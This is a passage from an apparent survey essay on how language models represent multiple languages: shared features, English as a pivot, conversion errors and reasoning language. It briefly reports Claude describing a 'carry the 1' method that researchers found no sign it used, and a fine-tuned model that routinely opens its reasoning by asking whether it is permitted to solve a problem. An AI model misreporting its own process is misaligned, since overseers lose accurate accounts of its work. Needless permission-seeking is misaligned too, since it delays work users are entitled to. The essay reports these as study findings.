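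Dominant languages had fewer of these features than other languages, both in the researchers' own models and in Llama-3.2-1B. We would expect this if the most common language in the training text becomes the default output, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested for Claude. The researchers' own models differ in little besides their training text, so they provide better evidence that the text creates the default than any comparison of finished models does.

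The training mixture also affected how well the models could use the shared features in languages other than English. The model trained on 90% English failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men". In most of the other languages, a group of features for men and women helped produce the answer "women", but this group was missing on the Arabic prompt. It appeared in the models trained on 50% English or less. When the researchers added the group to the 90% model's Arabic run, the model answered correctly. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, so the caveat about Claude's amplified synonym features applies here too.

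English activated language-independent features most strongly even in the balanced model. This is partly because the tokenizer cuts Arabic words into pieces that mean nothing on their own, and the first layers have to reassemble them. A language can therefore activate shared features weakly even if nothing in those features favours English.

### A second language changes the English concepts

If a model simply translated other languages into its existing English representations of concepts, learning Chinese or Dutch should leave those representations unchanged. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 models of 310 million parameters, some trained only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages.

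The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts fell between pairs of opposites, for example where "wedding dress" fell between red and white. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so they first rotated one model's hidden states to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 other English words. For each contrast, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ over a set of concepts $C$ is

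$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\Big|\,x_w^{a}\cdot u^{a} - x_w^{b}\cdot u^{b}\,\Big|$$

where $x_w$ is the hidden state for concept $w$ and $u$ is the direction from red to white. Two English-only models that differ only in their random starting values also disagree a little, so the researchers subtracted that amount.

The models disagreed to some extent in all 32 comparisons, and on average the disagreement was largest in the middle layers. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median disagreement was 0.16 or 0.18, depending on whether they were trained on the same English documents. When the researchers matched total training instead, which gave the English-only model twice as much English, the medians were 0.53 and 0.32. The amount of English clearly affects the disagreement, but so does the presence of another language.

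So the shared space is at least partly a compromise between the languages in the mixture, which counts against a fixed English code that models map other languages onto. It is less clear that concepts such as wedding dresses moved because of what Chinese or Dutch speakers write about them, since any additional training might move them. Different languages did push some concepts toward opposite ends of a contrast, but the published examples were chosen to illustrate such reversals, and each bilingual model learned from only about 50 million tokens of English.

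English does not seem to be uniquely good at supporting other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on a group of Slavic languages or a group of languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the main language. When the main language made up no more than 50% of the training text, English and Russian were about equally good at helping the models predict text in the smaller languages. When those languages had very little text, a related main language helped more. The paper calls the main language a "pivot", referring only to its role in the training text.

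### Nine languages in nine separate models

All of these models process several languages with the same weights, which may force them to represent the languages similarly. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues avoided this by comparing models that were each trained on a single language: English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. The models had the same 125-million-parameter architecture but shared no training text, vocabulary or weights. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language.

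The fifth number in one model's hidden state has nothing to do with the fifth number in another's, so comparing the vectors directly is pointless. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between sentences instead. For each model, it takes a table of how similar every sentence is to every other sentence, and then measures how well the two tables match. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' hidden states for the same sentences, after subtracting each model's average. The tables are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and

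$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a model's hidden states or scaling them all by the same factor does not change the result.

In an invented example, each hidden state is a single number, and both models assign 1 to two sentences about snow and −2 to a sentence about football. CKA is then 1. If we reorder the second model's sentences so that its football sentence lines up with one of the first model's snow sentences, CKA falls to 0.25. It doesn't reach zero because some resemblance remains by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed a shuffled baseline, keeping one language's sentences in order and putting the other's in random order.

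Across all 36 language pairs, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For individual words, the averages were 0.38 and 0.03. Languages with similar grammar tended to have more similar models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between CKA and grammatical distance.

Stray English in the training text is an unlikely explanation. The researchers checked 5,000 lines of each corpus, and a language identifier confidently labelled at most 0.1% of each of the eight non-English samples as English. That is about 1 megabyte out of 1,000.

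The same family includes models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text per language, and similarity increased at every step. The 5 and 10 megabyte models have only 39 million parameters, so the step from 10 to 100 megabytes increases both the amount of text and the size of the model. The other two steps leave the architecture unchanged, so more text is enough to make the models more similar. Five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports a common structure in BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French.

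Models trained separately on different languages can develop similar representations, presumably because people write about much the same world in every language. So if a multilingual model represents French and Chinese sentences similarly, that isn't evidence that English caused the similarity.

The result also weakens similarity as evidence for shared machinery. A French model and a Chinese model running on different computers share no machinery, but their CKA is still high. High similarity therefore can't rule out a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running side by side. Zhang and colleagues came to a similar point with a different approach when they found nearly the same steps in GPT-2 and a Chinese-only model.

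Multilingual models have a common set of coordinates, which the separate models lack. In Claude or Llama-3, the same feature can be active on a sentence and its translation. Between Zhou and colleagues' separate models, the nearest hidden state in the other model belonged to the right translation only 0.2% of the time.

### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

A rotation fixed most of this. Zhou and colleagues took about 5,000 translated sentences for each pair of languages and used four fifths of them to find the rotation $W$ that brings one model's states closest to the other's:

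$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I}\;\lVert XW - Y\rVert^2$$

On the remaining sentences, the nearest state was now the right translation 88.7% of the time. More flexible mappings placed the states closer to their targets on average, but the nearest state was the right translation less often.

The researchers next tested whether a German model could use a rotated English state. The English model was given the prompt "The capital of France is". The researchers rotated its hidden states for "France" and inserted them into the German model while it processed the same sentence about another country. This raised the probability of "Paris" in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own states for France and about half for random vectors with similar statistics. In French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, the rotated states worked in between 66% and 85% of cases.

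The paper's claim that the inserted state "flips" the prediction overstates the result. The researchers counted any rise in the probability of Paris, so the German model may often have still ranked the original capital higher. They also chose the starting layer that gave the clearest results for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the figure for German was 80%. It is still impressive that a rotation fitted to whole sentences could carry a fact about a single word into a model that had never processed English. The two models must have organised their knowledge of countries in similar ways, although connecting them took thousands of translations.

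### Better alignment without better transfer

If translations have similar hidden states inside a model, it seems natural that the model should use what it learned in one language when it works in the other. *Alignment without Transfer* tested this by changing the tokenizer. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Each tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers fewer languages has more whole words for each.

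The researchers measured alignment as the share of sentences whose true translation had the most similar hidden state, in both directions. Tokenizers for fewer languages raised alignment considerably in layers 0 to 8. From layer 9 on, it was high with any tokenizer.

They measured transfer by comparing a bilingual model with a monolingual one that had seen the same amount of the target language:

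$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text in the target language. A positive value means that learning the other language helped, and a negative value means that it hurt. The results below are averages over the four language pairs.

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
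|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

The tokenizer made no clear difference in either direction. The language pair mattered more. Learning English helped with French, made little difference to German and slightly worsened results in Arabic and Chinese.

However, transfer measures the net effect of training on two languages together. The languages compete for the same billion parameters, which may cancel out a real benefit from sharing. The flat results show that alignment does not guarantee a net benefit, but they don't rule out that the model uses alignment.

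Von Rad and colleagues therefore also tested shared use directly. For each fact that a model knew in both languages, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in English, switched them off and asked the question in, say, French. They compared the damage $d$ with that from switching off the neurons found in French. From each they subtracted the damage $b$ caused by switching off neurons for a different fact:

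$$\text{sharing} = \frac{d_{\text{English}} - b_{\text{English}}}{d_{\text{French}} - b_{\text{French}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the English neurons matter as much to the French answer as the French ones do. With the 419-language tokenizer, sharing was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it rose to 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic but hardly changed for Chinese. The tokenizer therefore affected how much two languages stored facts in the same neurons, though it did not affect transfer.

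The value of 0.10 for Arabic best illustrates why alignment does not prove shared use. Alignment in that model was already high in the upper half of the layers, but the neurons that mattered for a fact in English had only a tenth of the specific effect on the Arabic answer that the Arabic neurons had. As with multilingual BERT, a modest shared part is enough to find the right translation, and later layers may still look up the fact using the part that differs between the languages.

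A better tokenizer also makes a better model overall, because the same number of tokens covers more text. When the researchers controlled for model quality, about three quarters of the tokenizer's effect on alignment remained, and half to two thirds of its effect on sharing. They trained each configuration only once. Every bilingual model included English, so the study can't show whether French and Arabic would share as much with each other.

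### From small models to large ones

These experiments are most informative about whether models need English or shared weights to represent different languages similarly. A model with 177.6 million parameters developed shared features without any English, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model would need English more. The separate models show that similar representations can arise without shared weights, regardless of how they arise in Claude.

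How strongly a large model favours English is much harder to infer from these small experiments. In the mixture with 90% English, each other language had 2.5% of the text, about 19 times the share of Chinese in Llama-2. But that was only 89 million tokens, while Llama-2 was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. A small experiment can't match both the share and the amount, and either could determine how much a language depends on English. A larger model also has more room for both shared and separate components, and comparisons across sizes have not established which grows faster. Zhou and colleagues stopped at about 1 billion parameters because most larger models described as monolingual have learned from some text in other languages.

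The next experiment is to train two models with several billion parameters that differ only in their training data, one on 90% English and the other on 90% Chinese. If the middle layers of the mostly Chinese model decoded to Chinese, and Chinese steering vectors worked best in it, we could be fairly confident that models favour English because so much of their training data is English.

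## Errors between languages and the language of written reasoning

Models often answer a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Chinese or Swahili. This is unexpected if a model stores its facts in a form that all its languages share, because it should then be able to recall a fact in every language or in none. But such a model may fail to convert the question into the shared form, fail to retrieve the fact, or retrieve the fact and fail to convert it into the language of the answer. The last failure could not occur if each language had separate machinery, because a Chinese part that had never learned a fact would have no fact to convert.

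### Ottawa in the middle layers, Toronto in the answer

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers decoded to "Ottawa", but the model answered "多伦多" (Toronto).

The case comes from a set of 2,619 facts, which the researchers used to test Llama-2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. They checked whole answers because a correct first token can be misleading. For example, BLOOM placed an Antarctic mountain in South America, whose Chinese name, "南美洲", starts with the same character as "南极洲" (Antarctica).

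To find out when Llama-2 works out each part of an answer, researchers compared its hidden states for questions in different languages. Around layer 9, the states for questions about different kinds of fact diverged, so the model had probably identified what it needed to look up. From layer 12, the states for questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain also diverged, as the model retrieved the answers. The states for translations of the same question stayed similar until layer 28, when the model began converting the answer into the question's language.

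The researchers then looked at wrong answers. On average, the correct answer climbed the rankings in the middle layers, and a wrong one overtook it in the last layers. They concluded that conversion was the main point of failure and tried skipping the last layers. For each language, they fitted a simple map from layer $n$ to the final layer $N$, using 25 correct answers for each kind of fact:

$$h_N \approx W h_n + b$$

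In Llama-2, $n$ was 30 out of 32. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The last layers therefore turn some answers that the model already has right into errors. But the map removed only about one error in six in both models, and average rankings cannot show what share of the errors began in conversion.

### Counting the failures

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B 477 facts to complete in each of five languages other than English. It completed 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model then failed to translate it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never ranked first.

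The conversion errors did not come from a general inability to translate. When the researchers asked the model to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right. They then averaged the difference between its hidden states on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added this vector at layer 21 while it answered factual questions. Among questions where the model had found the English answer, the share it converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The same vector worked for all five languages.

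A second vector, taken from prompts that contained five worked examples, improved retrieval. With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average. The second vector may have helped partly by indicating what kind of answer was expected. A sentence such as "The main religion in Thailand is" can continue in many ways, and examples show that one word should follow. Giving the model the five examples directly worked even better.

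The 78.3% also combines several kinds of error, including misread questions, failed retrievals and any facts that this small model does not know in English either. It would include any facts that the model retrieved in a form that did not decode to English.

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, allowed for other languages. They asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and counted a word as understood if a middle layer decoded to a correct translation in any of them. The share of failures due to conversion is then

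$$\frac{\text{words right in some middle layer} - \text{words right at the end}}{\text{words wrong at the end}}$$

Conversion into the target language accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. The highest share was 91.1%, for Llama-3.1 translating from Spanish into Marathi. Aya-23 mostly failed to understand Telugu words, only 25.3% of which produced a correct translation in any middle layer, compared with 84.6% of Spanish words. In a smaller test, Llama-3.1-70B understood about as many words as the 8B model but converted more of them.

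These shares probably exaggerate conversion failures. A word could count as correct in any of several middle layers and dozens of languages, but the final output had to match a listed translation exactly. Only 30.7% of the correct middle-layer answers in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1 were in English, which is hard to reconcile with a conversion step that always starts from an English word.

### Anna Faris in Italian

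Questions with an intermediate step show more about retrieval. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where the American actor Anna Faris is a citizen. It answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. The English question activated a group of neurons for America, while the Italian one activated a group for Canada. Toronto is also the wrong capital for Canada, the same error that Llama-2 made in Chinese.

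When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the Italian answer changed to "Washington". They argue that the model stores the knowledge in neurons shared across languages, and that a few attention heads fail to direct the Italian question to it. But because the intervention supplied Faris's nationality, it shows only that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian. It doesn't show that the model could have recalled his nationality from an Italian prompt.

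They also retrained only the 40 attention heads that mattered most, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese doubled from 10.0% to 20.3%, and it also rose in the other seven languages tested, as expected if the languages share these heads. However, retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead produced about two thirds of the average gain, so the chosen heads may differ less from the rest than the explanation requires. The original model also answered only 23.0% of the questions correctly in English, so it may not have known the answers to most of them.

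von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tried to reduce such inconsistencies by training models on facts in 12 languages with rewards pooled across the languages. The training went along with less language specialisation inside the models.

### Misunderstood questions in Swahili

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it easier to test whether they understood the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, gave Qwen3-4B school maths problems in ten languages. It solved 96.5% of the English problems and 29.3% of the Swahili ones. When the researchers began its reasoning with a correct English translation of the problem, its accuracy on the Swahili problems rose to 88.0%.

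To measure conversion errors, they took the answer from the written reasoning instead of the final reply, which raised accuracy only to 31.7%. With both changes it reached 90.1%. If $S_0$ is the normal accuracy, $S_U$ the accuracy with the translation, $S_T$ the accuracy with the answer taken from the reasoning, and $S_{UT}$ the accuracy with both, the contribution of understanding is

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big]$$

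In Swahili, understanding accounts for 58.6 points of the 67.2-point gap, or 87%. By the same method, conversion accounts for 3%, and the researchers attribute the remaining 10% to the reasoning itself. The share for understanding is much lower in languages with more training text, such as German, where it is about a fifth of an 8.5-point gap.

The table compares the measured shares. Those for Qwen3-4B are shares of the gap with English, and the others are shares of all errors.

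| Model and task | Before conversion | In conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts in five languages (Lu and colleagues) | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Aya-23-8B, words from Spanish (Bafna and colleagues) | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| Aya-23-8B, words from Telugu | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, words from Spanish | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, words from Telugu | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths in Swahili (Kang and colleagues) | 97%, of which 87% understanding | 3% |

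The task explains much of the variation. The answers to maths problems are numbers, which hardly need converting into the target language, while to translate a word into Marathi the model must produce a Marathi word. Models seem to fail mainly at understanding when the question is in a language that is rare in their training text, and mainly at conversion when the answer must be in such a language. Both kinds of failure are consistent with a shared internal representation that models can convert to and from more easily in some languages than in others.

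Models sometimes give the right answer in the wrong language. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, gave Qwen-3-32B general-knowledge questions with instructions either in the question's language or in English. English instructions reduced the share of answers in the question's language from 45.2% to 8.4%, although accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.5%. Replying in English to English instructions is hardly an error, but more than half of the answers were in the wrong language even when the instructions were in the question's language. Retraining only the last few layers raised the share in the right language above 98% without reducing accuracy. This fits other researchers' finding that features in the late layers select the language of the answer.

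### French requests, English reasoning

For models that write out their reasoning, "thinking in English" can also mean that the written reasoning is in English. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had learned to imitate R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gave it problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, and told it which language to reason in. When the problem was in French and the model was told to reason in French, about 97% of its reasoning was in English. When both languages were Japanese, 80% of its reasoning was in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. But it almost always complied when both were German or both were Russian.

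Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the same contrast in this model on general-knowledge questions. It wrote 87% of its reasoning in German when asked to use German, but only 5% in French when asked to use French. Both are common European languages, so it is hard to see how an inner language could explain the difference. A quirk of the reasoning examples in its training seems more likely. Two Qwen3 models complied even less, writing at most 7% of their reasoning in the requested language for 12 of the 15 languages.

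*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes s1, a model trained on English reasoning examples. At least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. In most of the others, it quoted a phrase from the question and then reasoned about it in English.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that most models still reason mainly in English, but Qwen-3-235B-Thinking reasoned entirely in the language of the question. MiMo-V2-Flash did so for 100% of Telugu questions, 84% of Spanish ones and 60% of Bengali ones. Spanish is far more common online than Telugu, so the amount of training text in each language does not explain that order.

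Models also switch languages partway through their reasoning. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models generally mixed languages more as the number of islanders increased, and they did so most when the puzzle was in neither English nor Chinese. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the mixing of English and Chinese to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Forcing a model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy on a set of maths problems, so the mixing seems to be useful.

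### The cost of forcing another language

Instructing a model to reason in a particular language often fails, but the model usually continues in whatever language its reasoning starts in. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning, a promise to think in the requested language. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over 11 languages.

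| Questions | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| School maths | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

Forcing the language reduced accuracy on the two harder sets. On school maths the model already complied, so there was little to change.

Zhao and colleagues used the same method on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 42% to 20% in Yoruba, which is worse than guessing among four options. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1 improved from 65% to 75% in Hindi and from 68% to 79% in Spanish. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on the model as well as the language.

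In the study of language mixing, the researchers instead controlled the script, by blocking all tokens in other scripts while the model reasoned. Forcing Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44–115%, depending on the model, but lowered it on Chinese puzzles. If these models always reasoned best in English, accuracy on the Chinese puzzles should have risen too.

*DeepSEA* (2026) tested models on questions in Southeast Asian languages and found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the question's language. The difference was smallest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison also changed the language of the instructions, so the language of the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

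### More training data, a smaller cost

Models have been trained on far more reasoning in English than in other languages, which could explain why they are less accurate when they reason in those languages. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that they think in English and translate each step. Similarly, a person who has only studied calculus in English may struggle to explain it in their mother tongue, whatever language they think in.

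*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, a July 2026 case study, describes attempts to train models to reason in Japanese. On Japanese questions, only 33–43% of Qwen-3-8B's reasoning texts contained any hiragana, a script used only for Japanese. The figure was 53–73% for the Swallow version of the model, which had further training on Japanese text. Rewards for reasoning in Japanese brought the Swallow model to 100% within a few hundred training steps. The original Qwen-3-8B was still at 3.1% after 15,000 steps, because it almost never produced Japanese reasoning that could earn the reward.

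The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, roughly matched English reasoning on most English tests but did worse on Japanese versions of maths and science tests. The paper suggests that the training mixture was the cause, because most of the tasks were in English even though the reasoning was in Japanese. Japanese reasoning did not help with Japanese culture either. On a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, CAT-Thinking scored 86.7% and Swallow scored 88.3%. CAT-Thinking also did worse than Swallow on moral questions translated from English, so the lower scores were probably a general effect of training mostly on maths, code and logic.

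Training affected the reasoning in other ways. For example, 84.8% of CAT-Thinking's reasoning texts began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. This probably doesn't reflect an inner need for permission, and a habit of reasoning in English may likewise come from training.

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, tested the effect of training data more directly. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same questions and answers, using about 10 billion tokens per copy. One copy learned to reason in that language and the other in English. The copy that reasoned in English scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average across five tests. On AIME, it scored 5 to 7 points higher in most languages and 12 points higher in Swahili.

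For French on AIME, the gap was 7 points. The paper cites an earlier gap of about 17 points for the same base model, from a study with at most a few thousand training examples per language, compared with roughly 500,000 here. More data therefore seems to remove over half of the gap. The rest could still reflect an inner preference for English, but there are simpler explanations. The non-English reasoning was machine-translated from English in pieces, with some loss of coherence, and the base model had probably already read more English.

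### Why the written language does not settle the hidden one

When a model writes its reasoning in French, its layers could use a code shared across languages and convert the result into French at the end, as they could for a French reply. Reasoning written in English is equally compatible with a shared code, an English pivot or separate machinery for English.

Lasbordes and colleagues provide the best evidence that the language a model writes in can be separated from its internal reasoning. They took the middle layers of a model trained to reason in English and put them into models trained to reason in other languages, without further training. The models still wrote their reasoning in French, German or Swahili, but they performed better. The swap closed 89% of the average gap with English reasoning for French, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese, and the Spanish model slightly outperformed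 English reasoning. This suggests that much of what the middle layers learn from English reasoning is useful in any language.

The averages somewhat overstate how well the method works. On school maths, the French model with swapped layers beat the one that reasoned in English, and this offset a remaining deficit elsewhere in the average. On AIME, where the gap was widest, the swap closed only about half the gap for French and less than a quarter for Swahili. The experiment also cannot show whether the transplanted layers use English words or a language-independent code.

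The Japanese case study used the logit lens to compare the hidden states of two models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, at the first word of their reasoning. Swallow was about to write in English and CAT-Thinking in Japanese, but the overall share of English tokens was similar in both until the last few layers. The token count could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, so the models may differ more than this measure shows.

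The study of language mixing suggests a closer link. For Hindi and Arabic puzzles, the share of each script in the decoded hidden layers correlated with its share in the written reasoning, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.996. But each correlation rests on only seven difficulty levels, and harder puzzles could increase the use of Latin script in the hidden layers and in the written reasoning for separate reasons. For Hindi, the hidden layers decoded mainly to Latin script at every level shown, even though the models also wrote in Devanagari.

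The written steps may not determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted errors into them, then checked whether the answers changed. Models depended on the text less in English than in other languages, and larger models depended on it less than smaller ones. If a large model reasons in English but would have given the same answer without the written steps, the language of those steps is poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

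## Whether a shared code means human concepts

Middle layers that learned to reason in English can improve a model that writes its reasoning in French, so they must compute something useful in both languages. Many researchers call the contents of this shared code concepts. Brinkmann and colleagues do so for grammar, and Anthropic describes "a shared abstract space where meanings exist". The word suggests that a shared feature for snow represents what people have in mind when they talk about snow. To get from translated text to that conclusion takes an argument that researchers rarely spell out:

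1. A text and its translations share a meaning.
2. A feature that is active on all the translations, and not on unrelated text, tracks what they share.
3. What they share is a human concept, or several.

If all three premises are true, the feature represents a human concept. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the test in the second premise, concluded only that the model represents its input in a form unified across languages.

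On the rival view, models share features between languages, but these features need not be human concepts. A feature groups texts in whatever way helps to predict the next word, and people may have no concept that covers the same texts. Such a grouping is a model-specific abstraction. Schut and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models use universal concepts or concepts centred on the dominant language of the training text, but a model-specific abstraction need not be either.

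### Translations with different neighbours

"Neige" and "snow" clearly mean much the same. But part of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and these can differ between languages. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared such relations among 196 basic words in 81 languages. They took each word's final hidden state in multilingual BERT and in a similar model, XLM-R-large, and measured how different every pair of words was within each language. They then compared two languages by

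$$d = 1 - \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences. The result is 0 if both languages rank the pairs in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Across all pairs of languages it averaged 0.91 in multilingual BERT and 0.93 in XLM-R-large.

These figures are hard to take literally, because they would mean that the languages have almost no structure in common, even in their words for hands and water. The method probably adds a lot of noise, since the researchers gave the models single words without context and used only the last layer, where language-specific information tends to be strong.

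Differences between kinds of words are more informative. Social and cultural words, including numerals, colours and words for time, had more similar relations across languages than words for nature and movement (0.87 against 0.92 in multilingual BERT, where lower means more similar). This may be surprising, since rivers and stones are much the same everywhere. XLM-R-large showed the same contrast, which remained when the words were grouped differently. For every kind of word, relations were also more similar between closely related languages.

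The first premise is therefore truer for some words and languages than for others. It is more likely to hold for whole sentences, because context narrows down what each word means. Even then, a translation can add information. Someone translating "Are you coming?" into French has to choose between "tu" and "vous", and the choice reveals how well the speakers know each other.

### Topics, names and the sum of 6 and 9

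A paragraph about a volcano has the same meaning as its translation, but the two also share a topic, the volcano's name and any dates. A feature that tracks only whether a text is about geology would therefore pass the test, because it would be active on both versions and inactive on an unrelated paragraph about football.

Sentences such as "The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor" would make a stricter baseline, because they have the same topic and words but different meanings. If they shared as many features as a sentence and its translation do, most shared features would probably not distinguish who did what.

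The experiment on opposites shows that some shared features represent specific content and not just a topic, because a general feature for questions about vocabulary could not have switched Claude's answer from the opposite of "small" to the opposite of "hot". However, Lindsey and colleagues chose to swap the features that most influenced the answer, and many others at the same position seemed to respond only to the words "small" and "hot". The experiment therefore does not show that most shared features represent specific content.

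A feature for addition shows how the second premise can fail. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit separately. One feature is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in texts that contain no sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which Claude had to predict when an observation would end. The observation had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the likely answer was minute 45.

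The feature was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. So the feature affected the year Claude predicted, just as it affects the answer in ordinary sums.

If someone translated the passage around that citation into French and Chinese, the numbers would stay the same, so the feature would presumably be active on every version and inactive on most unrelated text. It would pass the test in the second premise even though the sum isn't part of the passage's meaning. A translator doesn't need to know when the journal was founded. A shared feature can therefore track a calculation the model performs on a text rather than the text's meaning.

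The case gives some support to both views. The sum of 6 and 9 is an entry in the addition table that children memorise, and Claude applies it in very different settings, as we would expect if it had the concept. But people don't usually read citations by adding the last digits. Other features in the same calculation are stranger, such as one for adding something near 57. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but they found no sign that it had done so.

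### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine challenged the idea that matching use is enough to fix a meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a suitable translation could make "rabbit part" fit again.

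Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do and still contradict each other, with no further fact to make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. A researcher who labels features faces a similar problem. If a feature is active on texts about rabbits in every language, the label "rabbit" fits, but so do other labels.

If Quine was right, there is also no fact about whether an English speaker and a French speaker have the same concept of a rabbit. The rival claim that a model's concepts differ from human ones would then be as indeterminate as the claim that they match.

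Other philosophers have argued that the way people use words can settle more about their meaning than Quine allowed. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1975 that words combine with other words. If "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, speakers should accept "white gavagai" when a brown rabbit with a white foot runs past. If they accept it only for white rabbits, they are probably talking about rabbits. Researchers can test features in a similar way by combining them. Claude's size features, together with its features for opposites, led to the word for "large" in each language. A concept of smallness should have this effect, but there is no reason to expect it from a mere detector of the word "small".

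Two labels can match on every text tested so far and differ on the next one. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing more texts, provided they know which texts are likely to reveal a difference.

### Human text and human-looking concepts

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. An abstraction that is good at predicting this text will therefore tend to follow the distinctions people make, even if it isn't quite the same as any human concept. Suppose that a feature disagrees with the human concept on a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary texts. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen texts reveal no disagreement is

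$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

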